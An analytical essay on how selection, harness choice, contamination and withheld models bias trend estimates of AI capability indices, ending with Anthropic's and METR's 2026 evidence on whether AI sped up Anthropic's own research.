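
### Why a fair test needs saved vintages

Today's table can differ from an earlier edition even after later models are deleted. In the September 2026 edition of the ECI, the scores of record-setting models from June to December 2025 rise by 13.5 points a year. The last of these models, GPT-5.2 Pro, was missing from the earlier edition, even though that edition includes models released a few days later. The scores of the record-setters available then rose by only 10.4 points a year. A test on the September data would therefore make it look as if the method could have detected a faster pace than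 the data showed at the time.

According to METR's update log, METR added Gemini 3 Pro 77 days after its release and GPT-5.2 after 55 days. A test that enters each horizon on the model's release date would therefore detect changes weeks earlier than was possible in real time. The log also shows that METR published Claude Opus 4.6's horizon on 20 February 2026, eleven days before the correction, so a real-time method would first have received the uncorrected value.

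METR publishes most of what such a test needs. Its website shows results for both the original suite and version 1.1, with links to the raw data and the analysis code. The code still includes the penalty that led to the March correction, but with a setting that makes it negligible. Restoring the old setting should reproduce the earlier figures, at least approximately.

Epoch AI provides the exact data behind its September 2026 analysis as a download, and its earlier analysis includes a table of scores up to December 2025. These two snapshots are useful, but they don't record every update. Their coverage also differs because Epoch AI relaxed its usual rules in the earlier edition to include models from before 2023.

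datamager had to recover old Artificial Analysis leaderboards from the Internet Archive. Raschka, who maintains an online gallery of AI models, avoids this problem by storing the date of each data download and checking the index version before updating a score. Anyone who plans to test a real-time method later can do the same, saving the full table at every update with the release dates and intervals.

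## How do selective reporting and selective release distort the trend?

Saved vintages preserve published scores but not the ones developers withheld. Developers decide which models to release, which tests to report and which settings to use. This selection raises the level of a trend, but it changes the slope only if it grows or shrinks over time.

Suppose a developer measures k equally good versions of a model and publishes only the highest score. If the errors are normal and independent, the published score is too high by this much on average:

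| Results to choose from (k) | Excess in standard errors | Excess in ECI points, with a standard error of 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.8 |
| 27 | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 4.5 |

If a developer always publishes the best of ten scores, its published scores are always about 2.8 points too high, so a line through them still has the right slope. But if the number of scores it chooses from rises from one to ten within a year, a true pace of 14 points a year looks like 16.8, and if the number falls from ten to one, it looks like 11.2.

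The excess also depends on the noise. Epoch AI's intervals imply a standard error of 0.7 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.7 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Publishing the best of ten runs would inflate GPT-5.1's score by 1.1 points and GPT-5.6 Sol's by 2.7, so the slope can change even if the developer's reporting habits stay the same. These inflation figures are on the high side for the ECI, because part of the error comes from the index's mix of benchmarks, which rerunning a model doesn't change.

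### Why a series of records is biased too

A frontier series is biased even if every developer publishes everything, because it includes only record scores, and a model is more likely to set a record when its score is too high by chance. The size of the bias depends on how many models compete. In the next table, models come out at even intervals, their true scores lie exactly on a line that rises by 14 points a year, and each measured score has a standard error of 1.8 points.

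| Contenders a year | Share that set a record | Average excess of the record scores, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 72% | 0.6 |
| 16 | 50% | 1.2 |
| 32 | 32% | 1.7 |

If the number of contenders rose from 8 to 32 in a year, the records would overstate that year's progress by about one point. This error is small for the ECI, but it can matter more on a leaderboard where the top scores are close together.

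Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured this bias, known as the winner's curse, on 14 benchmarks. One was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems from open-source projects. They drew 268 of its tasks at random, allowing repeats, ranked all the models again, and recorded how far the new winner's score on those tasks exceeded its score on the full set. They averaged this difference over 5,000 draws and scaled it down to allow for the smaller number of tasks. By this estimate, the scores of the two leaders, tied at 79.2%, were 0.9 percentage points too high.

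Across the 14 benchmarks, the top score was too high by an estimated 0.09 to 3.86 points. The two largest overestimates were on benchmarks with only 50 tasks. To check the method, Xu and colleagues ranked models on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored them again on the other half. The winner's score was off by 2.4 points on average before the correction and 0.7 after it.

The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. This makes individual records weak evidence of progress. Luck inflates each record, but it inflated the previous one too, so it distorts the gain between them only if the amount of inflation changes. The small rises therefore don't mean that half the year's progress was luck.

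### Private testing of many versions

The best-documented case of best-of-k selection comes from Chatbot Arena, a website that rates models by having people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some developers privately tested many versions there and published the rating of only one. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and ten from Google between January and March 2025.

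Singh and colleagues also submitted the same model twice under different names. The two copies received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. In a second trial, two versions of a larger model received 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The paper discloses that several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of the paper and points out that the margins of error for the two copies overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer who publishes only the best of several ratings exploits that noise. If those margins are 95% intervals, each rating has a standard error of about 11 points, and the best rating among ten identical copies would be about 17 points too high on average.

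The two sides also disagree about the size of the gain:

| Estimate | Versions tested | Gain in rating points | Spread between versions needed for that gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, summary of findings | 10 | about 100 | 65 |
| Singh and colleagues, description of the simulation | 20 | about 50 | 27 |
| LMArena, after 3,000 votes | 50 | about 11 | 5 |

The last column uses the best-of-k formula to calculate the standard deviation of the ratings a developer would choose from. LMArena's figure fits the noise expected after 3,000 votes. The larger gains require either far fewer votes or versions that differ in quality. LMArena says an early version of the simulation used an arbitrary spread unrelated to the site's data.

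If the versions do differ, part of the gain is real, because the developer has found a better model. LMArena considers this a benefit of private testing and says the rest of the gain fades as people cast new votes after the release. Under its new plan, if a developer has tested more than ten versions at once, the published rating will be provisional until it has 2,000 fresh votes. Those votes should remove most of the luck from the rating, but a trend fitted to launch-day ratings would still include that luck.

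The blogger Simon Willison objected that LMArena's first reply did not address developers picking the best of dozens of versions and hiding the rest. The hidden ratings matter for the trend because without them outsiders can't tell whether the number of versions developers pick from has changed. Singh and colleagues recommend that LMArena publish every rating permanently and limit how many versions a developer can test at once, for example to three.

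### Choosing which results to report

Developers can also choose which benchmark results to publish. Suppose a model's results on ten benchmarks, converted to index points, scatter around its true capability with a standard deviation of 4 points. An index that uses all ten is right on average. If the developer publishes only the five most flattering results, their average is 3 points too high. A gradual shift from complete to selective reporting over a year would add 3 points to that year's apparent progress.

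Choosing a different model for each benchmark has a similar effect. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said that the team behind Llama 4 did this to get better results. If an analyst combines such scores, the result doesn't describe any single model.

The choice of settings is harder to notice. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) studied embedding models, which turn text into numbers for search and similar uses. It compared the published scores with the range of scores the same models got from various reasonable instructions. For most models, the published score was above the middle of that range. The developers may not have meant to mislead anyone, since they could have reported the score from the instruction that worked best during development.

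Outsiders can rarely check such choices using the developers' own documents. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined the technical reports of 40 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Only eight reports included any third-party evaluation. Twenty-two took at least some of the competing models' scores from other reports, which may have used different settings.

However, the scores developers report aren't always inflated. Epoch AI compared developers' own scores on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, with its own runs of models released between 2023 and 2025. Most of the scores agreed closely, and systematic overestimation seemed rare. This is reassuring for simple tests, but developers can adjust few settings on a multiple-choice test and many more on tests where a model works through a long task with software tools.

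### How much difference can a harness make?

Switching the harness changed GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 percentage points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15, according to Epoch AI figures reported by The Decoder. Epoch AI writes in Gradient Updates that every stage of testing involves similar choices, so any two scores are hard to compare.

A more extreme case came in September 2026, when ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a best score of 62.7% on the standard harness and 99.9% on another, the Provider Adapter. The standard harness is the same for all developers and requires the model to write down anything it will need later. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI-designed features to keep the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and to condense long histories.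 Even with reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter.

As TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, people widely compared the 99.9% with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, even though Sol's score came from the standard harness. TNW had made the same comparison in its launch coverage. With both models on the standard harness, the gain is 55 percentage points instead of 92. On a logistic scale like the ECI's, which stretches differences near 100%, comparing scores from different harnesses makes the gain look about three times as large as it does when both models use the standard one.

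OpenAI had argued in July that the standard harness understates what its models can do. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness deleted Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI recommends these settings because they match how people use its products.

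Either harness can support a trend if testers use the same one for every model, but the slope may still be biased. If developers increasingly train models to rely on retained reasoning, a harness that deletes it lowers scores more with each generation, and the measured slope will be too low. A harness that changes with each provider's products makes the slope too high, because the slope then includes improvements in the software around the model. ARC Prize now reports labelled results from both harnesses, which gives analysts two consistent series.

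Such changes can also happen in independent testing. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that Epoch significantly upgraded its harness for that benchmark in February 2026. Unless Epoch reruns the older models, the upgrade will look like progress.

### Training for the test, and tests aimed at weaknesses

Training on a benchmark's questions can inflate a score much more than picking lucky results can, even up to the maximum, because the score then partly measures memory. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes that benchmark as increasingly contaminated in this way and recommends the newer SWE-bench Pro. If contamination has grown from one generation of models to the next, the slope on the old benchmark overstates the pace of progress.

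Outsiders often have to trust a developer's word. According to *The Benchmark Trap*, OpenAI funded the creation of FrontierMath, kept this secret until it announced o3's results on the benchmark, and promised only verbally not to train on the problems. OpenAI may have kept that promise, but nobody can confirm it from the published score.

Developers can also train on similar tasks without using the test's own questions. Singh and colleagues trained a model on different mixtures of data and tested it on ArenaHard, a set of questions drawn from Chatbot Arena. As the share of Arena data rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate against a reference model rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its scores on other tasks improved little. LMArena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge, so the result may not apply to the live site. The experiment still shows that suitable data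 can double one score without a comparable gain elsewhere.

Not all targeted training distorts the trend. If a developer trains a model on thousands of programming problems and it becomes better at programming, the improvement is real, but it shouldn't be treated as general progress. Comparing the series with a benchmark that developers seem to have neglected, such as WeirdML V2, can help distinguish the two.

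Benchmark designers also select for questions that current models can't answer. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of correctly answering each of 1,000 candidate questions, and the designers keep the 700 or so that it gets wrong. Its official score at launch is 0%, but on a second attempt it would score about 30%. An equally capable model released a month later would also score about 30%, which would look like a breakthrough.

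The ECI could contain part of this error, since Ho and colleagues suspect that it rates the newest benchmarks as harder than they are. If so, the first models to do well on them get too much credit until more scores arrive. If each generation of models faces a similar share of new benchmarks, this raises ECI scores by a roughly constant amount. But a wave of new benchmarks would make progress look faster for a while.

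### Withheld models and bursts of releases

The public series describes the best released model, which may be well behind the best one that exists. If every developer waits three months before releasing a model, the public ECI frontier is 3.5 points too low at a pace of 14 points a year, and its slope is correct. When the delay changes, the slope changes too:

public pace = true pace × (1 − change in delay per year)

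If the release delay grows from zero to six months over a year, a true pace of 14 looks like 7. If the delay shrinks back to zero over the next year, the pace looks like 21. An observer would report that the pace halved and then tripled, although the pace inside the companies never changed. This is one reason why adding Anthropic's unreleased models to the chart, as thezvi did in 2026, can change the apparent trend.

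A developer may also cancel a model that doesn't beat its rivals. This barely affects a frontier series, which would have left the model out anyway, but a series meant to include every major release will be missing its weakest results.

Releases also tend to come in bursts. Singh and colleagues describe how a Google model took first place on Chatbot Arena on November 14, 2024, an OpenAI model took it on November 20, and another Google model took it on November 21. A line fitted to releases gives a week like this as much weight as a year with three releases, so an error shared by those models has too much influence on the trend.

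Using one value per day avoids this, but the usual practice of holding the frontier flat between records introduces another error, because the frontier falls behind steady progress during every gap. At 14 points a year, it lags by an average of 3.5 points when records come every six months, but only 0.8 points when they come every six weeks. Moving from the slower schedule to the faster one would therefore add 2.7 points of apparent progress.

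Epoch AI's interpolated daily values remove this lag, because they follow a straight line from each record to the next. But analysts can't draw the line after the latest record until the next one arrives, so they can't use this method to tell in real time whether a quiet spell is a slowdown. Ninety daily values between two records also contain only the information in those two scores, so an ordinary regression on the daily data would give a margin of error that is far too small.

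### Can analysts correct for selection?

Using only independent evaluations removes developers' choice of settings and of which results to publish. The ECI currently mixes independent and developer-reported scores, and Ho and colleagues note that outside sources generally don't use the same harness for every model. An analyst can fit the trend with and without those sources, and a large difference between the slopes would be a warning. But independent testers can evaluate only the models they have access to, and training for the test affects their results as much as developers' results.

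An analyst can use a fixed panel, choosing the developers and tests in advance and including every main release, whether or not it sets a record. Epoch AI's series of numbered releases comes close to this, and it led to the same main conclusions as Epoch's record series. A fixed panel removes the bias from counting only record-setting releases and most of the choice among versions, but its tests will eventually saturate, and it would miss a fast-improving new developer.

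Item response theory can correct for missing scores when a model was run only on the hard tests, but not when a developer withheld a result because it was disappointing. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) finds that simple averages rank systems less accurately as more scores are missing and the tests differ more in difficulty, and recommends item response theory instead.

The economist James Heckman proposed a method for that problem in 1979. It uses one equation for the score and another for the decision to publish it, and estimates how strongly the two are related:

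average published score = true average + ρσλ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the scores around their predicted values, and ρ is the correlation between a better-than-expected score and the decision to publish. λ depends on the share of scores that developers publish. It is zero if they publish everything, about 0.2 if they publish 90%, and about 0.8 if they publish 50%. If σ is four points and ρ is 0.5, a fall in that share from 90% to 50% within a year would add 1.2 points to the apparent progress.

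The correlation ρ is hard to estimate because the analyst never sees the unpublished scores. A reliable estimate needs an instrument, something that affects whether a score is published but not how good it is. Howe (2026), in *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty*, tried the method without an instrument on Papers with Code, an archive of published machine-learning results. In 8 of 13 fits, the estimate of ρ went to its limit of plus or minus one, a sign that the data could not determine it. The other fits included estimates of 0.87 for a pair of image-recognition tests and −0.90 for machine translation. Howe suggests conference page limits or dataset release dates as possible instruments.

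Giving more weight to the kinds of result that are rarely published doesn't remove the distortion. Howe simulated data in which publication depended strongly on unobserved luck. In regions with little data, reweighting produced 90% intervals that contained the true value only 43% of the time, even using the exact publication probabilities. Intervals from Heckman's method with a good instrument contained it 89% of the time.

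An analyst who can't estimate the selection effect can still bound the error it could cause in the slope. Suppose each score is inflated by anywhere from zero to 2.8 points, the excess from publishing the best of ten. The error is largest if all the early scores are accurate and all the later ones are inflated by the full 2.8 points, or the reverse.

| Period | Releases | Largest error in the slope, points a year |
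|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 5 | 6.7 |
| 1 year | 9 | 3.7 |
| 2 years | 17 | 2.0 |
| 5 years | 41 | 0.8 |

For the nine record-setting ECI models from June 2025 to June 2026, the 95% range of the slope is 12 to 20 points a year. In the worst case, it widens to roughly 8 to 24. The lower end of the wider range is about the pace before 2024, so if selection might have changed this much, one year of data can't rule out a return to that pace.

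The speed-up in 2024 is much harder to explain this way. The pace rose by about 7 points a year and stayed higher for more than two years, so inflation would have had to grow by at least 14 points, or nearly eight standard errors. Even picking the best of a million equally good results would inflate the score by only about five standard errors.

These bounds cover lucky results but not changes of harness or training for the test, which can raise scores far more than luck. To limit these effects, testers would have to rerun some older models on the new harness and score old and new models on questions that no developer has seen.

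## Was the jump of spring 2026 a faster trend or a single step?

A developer can run some of these checks on its own models, because it still has the old ones and has unpublished tests. Anthropic reported such a measurement in April 2026. Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave only to selected partners, scored 5.8 index points above the company's previous trend, a gain that would have taken five months at the old pace. Anthropic's models might have started to improve faster, or this one model might have been unusually strong. Later scores make a faster pace more likely for Anthropic, but the case is weaker for the industry as a whole.

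### Anthropic's version of the index

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, introduces the Anthropic ECI, or AECI. Anthropic applied Epoch AI's method to about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Few models have scores on both public and internal benchmarks, so the link between the two sets of benchmarks is weak, and AECI points aren't directly comparable with points on the public index.

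Anthropic considers the choice of benchmarks its greatest source of uncertainty. It uses the ones its staff regularly track, and another reasonable selection could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker. Most of them are also too easy for the model, which makes its score less certain. Anthropic estimates the uncertainty by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. But any two samples share most of their benchmarks, so the results vary too little. Unless Anthropic rescales the results, its intervals show only about half the error from the choice of benchmarks.

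Anthropic tests for a change of pace by calculating a slope ratio for the models that set a company record, using each model's best configuration. When Ho and colleagues ran a similar test on simulated series, it gave a false alarm in 38% of them on average.

The test helps Anthropic apply its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous abilities. The policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, for example by compressing two years of progress into one. Only acceleration caused by AI counts. Anthropic uses the slope ratio mainly to rule out such a speedup, reasoning that AI can't have doubled the overall pace if that pace hasn't risen. This reasoning has a gap, because AI could be contributing a great deal while other sources of progress weaken. If the ratio does rise, Anthropic has to investigate the cause separately.

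### Why the ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3

Anthropic tried a break at each of the three models before Mythos Preview and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3. With the latest break, at Claude Opus 4.6, the later line is fitted to only two models released two months apart, so a one-point error in Mythos Preview's score changes the slope by 6 points a year and the ratio by about 0.4. With a break at Claude Opus 4.5, the line is fitted to three models released over four and a half months, and the same error changes the ratio by less than 0.2.

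| Break at | Models on the later line | Slope before, points a year | Slope after | Ratio | Slope after from a single step alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 3 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 2 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 | 48 |

The last column assumes that the pace stayed at 13.6 points a year, Anthropic's later figure for the models up to Opus 4.6, and that Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend line. This single step produces almost exactly the slope that Anthropic measured from Opus 4.5, and most of the slope it measured from Opus 4.6. If Opus 4.6 had scored about three points below the line, that would explain the rest. So even a ratio of 4.3 was not evidence of a lasting change of pace.

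Anthropic also checked whether the ratio held up when it removed families of benchmarks and groups of models. In a second check, it refitted the whole index at each past release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model would have looked like a bend on the day it came out. That could happen because a new model usually has results on few tests that are hard enough for it. The card gives no figures for either check. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview did appear to be above the trend, but that the size of the bend varied significantly with the data and the method.

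### What the next models showed

Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after Mythos Preview and placed it about 1.0 point above the old line, or four weeks ahead of schedule. Opus 4.7 scored lower than Mythos Preview, so it set no record and did not affect the slope ratio. Some readers took its score as a sign that Mythos Preview was an outlier, but a weaker model can follow a stronger one even if the frontier has sped up, for example because it is cheaper to run. A model released only nine days later provides little evidence about the slope in any case.

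Opus 4.7's position near the old line fits better with an advantage particular to Mythos Preview, such as its size, than with a general improvement that Anthropic could apply at once to every model, which should have helped Opus 4.7 too. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, notes that Mythos cost about five times as much as its predecessor and may therefore be about five times larger. An unusually large increase in training compute brings future progress forward, but a developer can't keep repeating it. Todd also suggests that Anthropic may have been behind on the ECI and caught up.

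By autumn, Anthropic's estimates still pointed to faster progress. Its system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave a ratio of 1.7, according to Infobae. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports no sustained doubling of the pace due to AI. The two statements are compatible because 1.7 is below two and the ratio covers every cause of progress, not just AI.

### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

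The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis.

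METR estimates a slope ratio of 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to Globaia, a website of data charts, METR's graph shows the slope rising in October 2025 from about 15 AECI points a year to about 29. Overall, METR thinks Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but it wouldn't be surprised if they were improving 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The ratio is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 card mainly because METR included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Their training runs ended in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively.

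Including unreleased models can also distort the slope if the analyst doesn't use the same kind of date for every model. For example, if released models are dated by release and unreleased ones by the end of training, and release usually follows training by two months, the unreleased models will appear two months too early, a gap equal to 2.5 points at the old pace. If they make up the last third of the year, this raises the ratio by 0.1 to 0.2, about as much as the difference between 1.7 and 1.9.

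METR's figure also depends heavily on the method of analysis. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's alternative analyses. The low end of that range is well below the lower bound of the 95% interval, so the interval leaves out some of the uncertainty that comes from the choice of method. Lorica adds that most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and that progress on messier work could be slower. METR also mentions that growth may have been unusually slow in the earlier period, in which case part of the acceleration is a return to normal.

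### Could one step explain the whole year?

To work out the ratio METR would have found if Mythos Preview had been only a level jump, we can assume a year of evenly spaced models, from October 2025 to October 2026, with an underlying pace of 15 points a year and a step of 5.8 points halfway through. A new line fitted to that year's scores would be 1.6 times as steep as the old one, or 1.4 times if the two lines have to meet at the break.

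| Step halfway through the year, points | Ratio, separate lines | Ratio, joined lines |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 5.8 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 9 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 12 | 2.2 | 1.9 |

A single step would have to be 9 to 12 points to produce a ratio of 1.9, roughly twice the size of the step Anthropic measured. The ratio of 1.7 from the Haiku 5.5 card is much closer to what a step of the measured size would produce. This supports thezvi's view that a one-time jump can't explain the scores of the unreleased models.

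The evidence for a faster pace is only moderate. The lower end of METR's interval, 1.5, is within the range that a 5.8-point step would produce, and Mythos Preview's score has a wide margin of error. If its true score was 9 points above the line, a single step could explain the whole jump.

The strongest evidence for a lasting change is that the ratio has stayed high as models have been added. After a single step, it should fall each month, because each new model that follows the old pace flattens the fit. With separate lines, it would drop from about 2.1 when Mythos Preview came out to 1.6 in October and about 1.2 a year later. For a break at Opus 4.5, the ratio is so far near its starting value. However, different editions of the AECI may not be fully comparable, and the adjustment for dates could account for part of the rise since the Haiku 5.5 card.

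### Does the jump appear outside Anthropic?

The jump of spring 2026 is hard to see on the public ECI, because the frontier rose by about 16 points in the year to June 2026, close to its usual pace. If the whole industry had moved to 29 points a year in October 2025, the frontier would have risen by about 20 points by June. It actually rose by about 12, if we measure from Gemini 3 Pro's level in November and include the two earlier months at the same pace.

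Anthropic can speed up without moving the frontier if it starts behind. A developer that starts 6 points behind and gains 29 points a year, while the frontier gains 16, would catch up in less than six months. METR's own analysis is consistent with this, because its ratio falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes models from other developers.

METR offers two readings of the lower figure. If Anthropic really was behind in 2025, 1.4 is closer to the true change at the frontier. But other developers may have tuned their earlier models more closely to these benchmarks, which would make the 2025 frontier look too high and the progress since then too small. We can't tell from the public data which reading is right, because both predict the same scores, but we could with tests that no developer had seen.

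A newer reading of the public index suggests that the frontier may have begun to rise faster in autumn. Globaia's chart, which draws on Epoch AI's data, shows a record of 174 points for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Extending the trend from Fable 5's 162.5 points in June gives 168 to 169, so the new model is about five points above the trend, almost the same distance as Mythos Preview on the AECI. This is again a single score with an error of several points. GPT-4 has 122 points on this chart but had 126.2 in Epoch AI's September data, so the scale has also changed, and some of the five points could come from refitting the index.

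Cyber tests show a clearer acceleration, though in a narrower field. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, tracks the length of the security tasks that models can complete. It first estimated that this length doubled every eight months, then revised the figure to 4.7 months, which makes the trend 1.7 times as steep. Two newer models then exceeded both trends. Mythos Preview was especially strong in security work, scoring 83% on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known software flaws, against 67% for Opus 4.6. A developer's leap in security work can therefore raise the cyber trend much more than a general index.

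TasteVal's break in December 2025 is also close to METR's in October. Three measures therefore have a break in the same half-year, but two cover a single field and the third covers a single company. The public ECI, the broadest measure, shows the smallest change.

### Did AI research assistance cause it?

Even a certain change of slope wouldn't show what caused it. In April, Anthropic gave four reasons for thinking that AI had not doubled its pace:

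- The people behind the main advances told interviewers that they had made them without significant help from AI.
- The slope up to Mythos Preview reflects help from earlier models. Any effect of Mythos Preview on research would appear only in its successors.
- Technical staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive, but research also needs computing power to test ideas, so overall progress rises much less.
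- When Anthropic followed up early claims that the model had made a major research contribution on its own, the contributions turned out smaller than people first thought, or of a different kind.

The interviews are the most direct evidence, but Anthropic withheld the details as sensitive. The timing argument shows that Mythos Preview didn't cause its own jump, though earlier models could still have contributed. Anthropic also admits that it mainly checked claims of success, so it could have missed contributions that nobody had noticed.

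The argument about productivity is easier to examine. If a productivity gain U speeds up progress by a factor of

U^ε

then the elasticity ε says how strongly progress depends on researchers' output. Anthropic estimated that AI would double the pace only with a productivity gain roughly ten times the observed one, or about 40-fold, which implies an ε of about 0.19. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimated that a fourfold gain would speed up progress 1.75 times, which implies an ε of about 0.40.

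| Source of the elasticity | ε | Speed-up from a 4-fold gain | Speed-up from a 12-fold gain | Gain needed for a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.19 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 40-fold |
| Greenblatt | 0.40 | 1.75 | 2.7 | 5.6-fold |

By October, staff using Anthropic's best internal model estimated their gain at around 12-fold on average, according to The Indian Express. This is far beyond a doubling on Greenblatt's assumption, but well short of one on Anthropic's. METR treats the answers as very weak evidence because people gave them quickly in informal polls. Kwa (2026), who led METR's first time-horizon paper, used the amount of code instead. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, and Kwa infers from this that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' output. The calculation assumes that the newer code is as good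 and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

METR had already criticised Anthropic's reasoning about automated research. In its review of the company's February 2026 Risk Report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from AI automating research was very low, but didn't accept that the report had established this. The staff survey was too small, its questions were too coarse, and their wording could influence the answers. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. METR's more fundamental objection was that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it, which the report overlooked. These criticisms, set out in METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, concern Opus 4.6 and weaker models, not Mythos Preview. But Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview also cites a survey of only 18 people, and its main argument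 is that the model can't replace senior researchers, so the same objection partly applies to it.

The next dispute was over the wording of Anthropic's August Risk Report. The public version stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, where Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and the company considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report, and thought "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the public report understated the acceleration.

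In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. When an interval is as wide as METR's, any rule that depends on whether a ratio is above or below two will often give an arbitrary answer.

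In November, METR attributed much more of the acceleration to AI than Anthropic did in April. METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. For late 2025, it thinks that factors other than AI probably played a large part. The two judgements can both be right, because Anthropic was explaining the rise up to Mythos Preview and METR was explaining the pace half a year later. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, measured on a logarithmic scale, then AI alone makes progress 2^0.8 = 1.7 times as fast, which is below the doubling that Anthropic's policy sets as a threshold. Cotra nevertheless concluded from METR's report and the text of the policy that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

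Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Even people who saw that evidence could plausibly interpret some of it in several ways. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that revealing what drives the speed-up would help others go faster. He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis within weeks. The benchmark ratio of 1.9 is better supported than the 80% figure because METR published its chart of the scores and a full range of alternative results.

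How much progress to expect in 2027 depends on what caused the jump. Globaia reports that six forecasters at the AI Futures Project put METR's estimates into their model of AI research. In that model, 2027 brings about two years of progress at the old rate if the faster pace holds, and four to five years if each improvement in AI speeds up the next. Three writers at the publication Scheme argue that METR's data fit both accounts equally well. They also consider a third possibility, that the jump came from one larger training run and the real acceleration is only 1.2 to 1.5 times.
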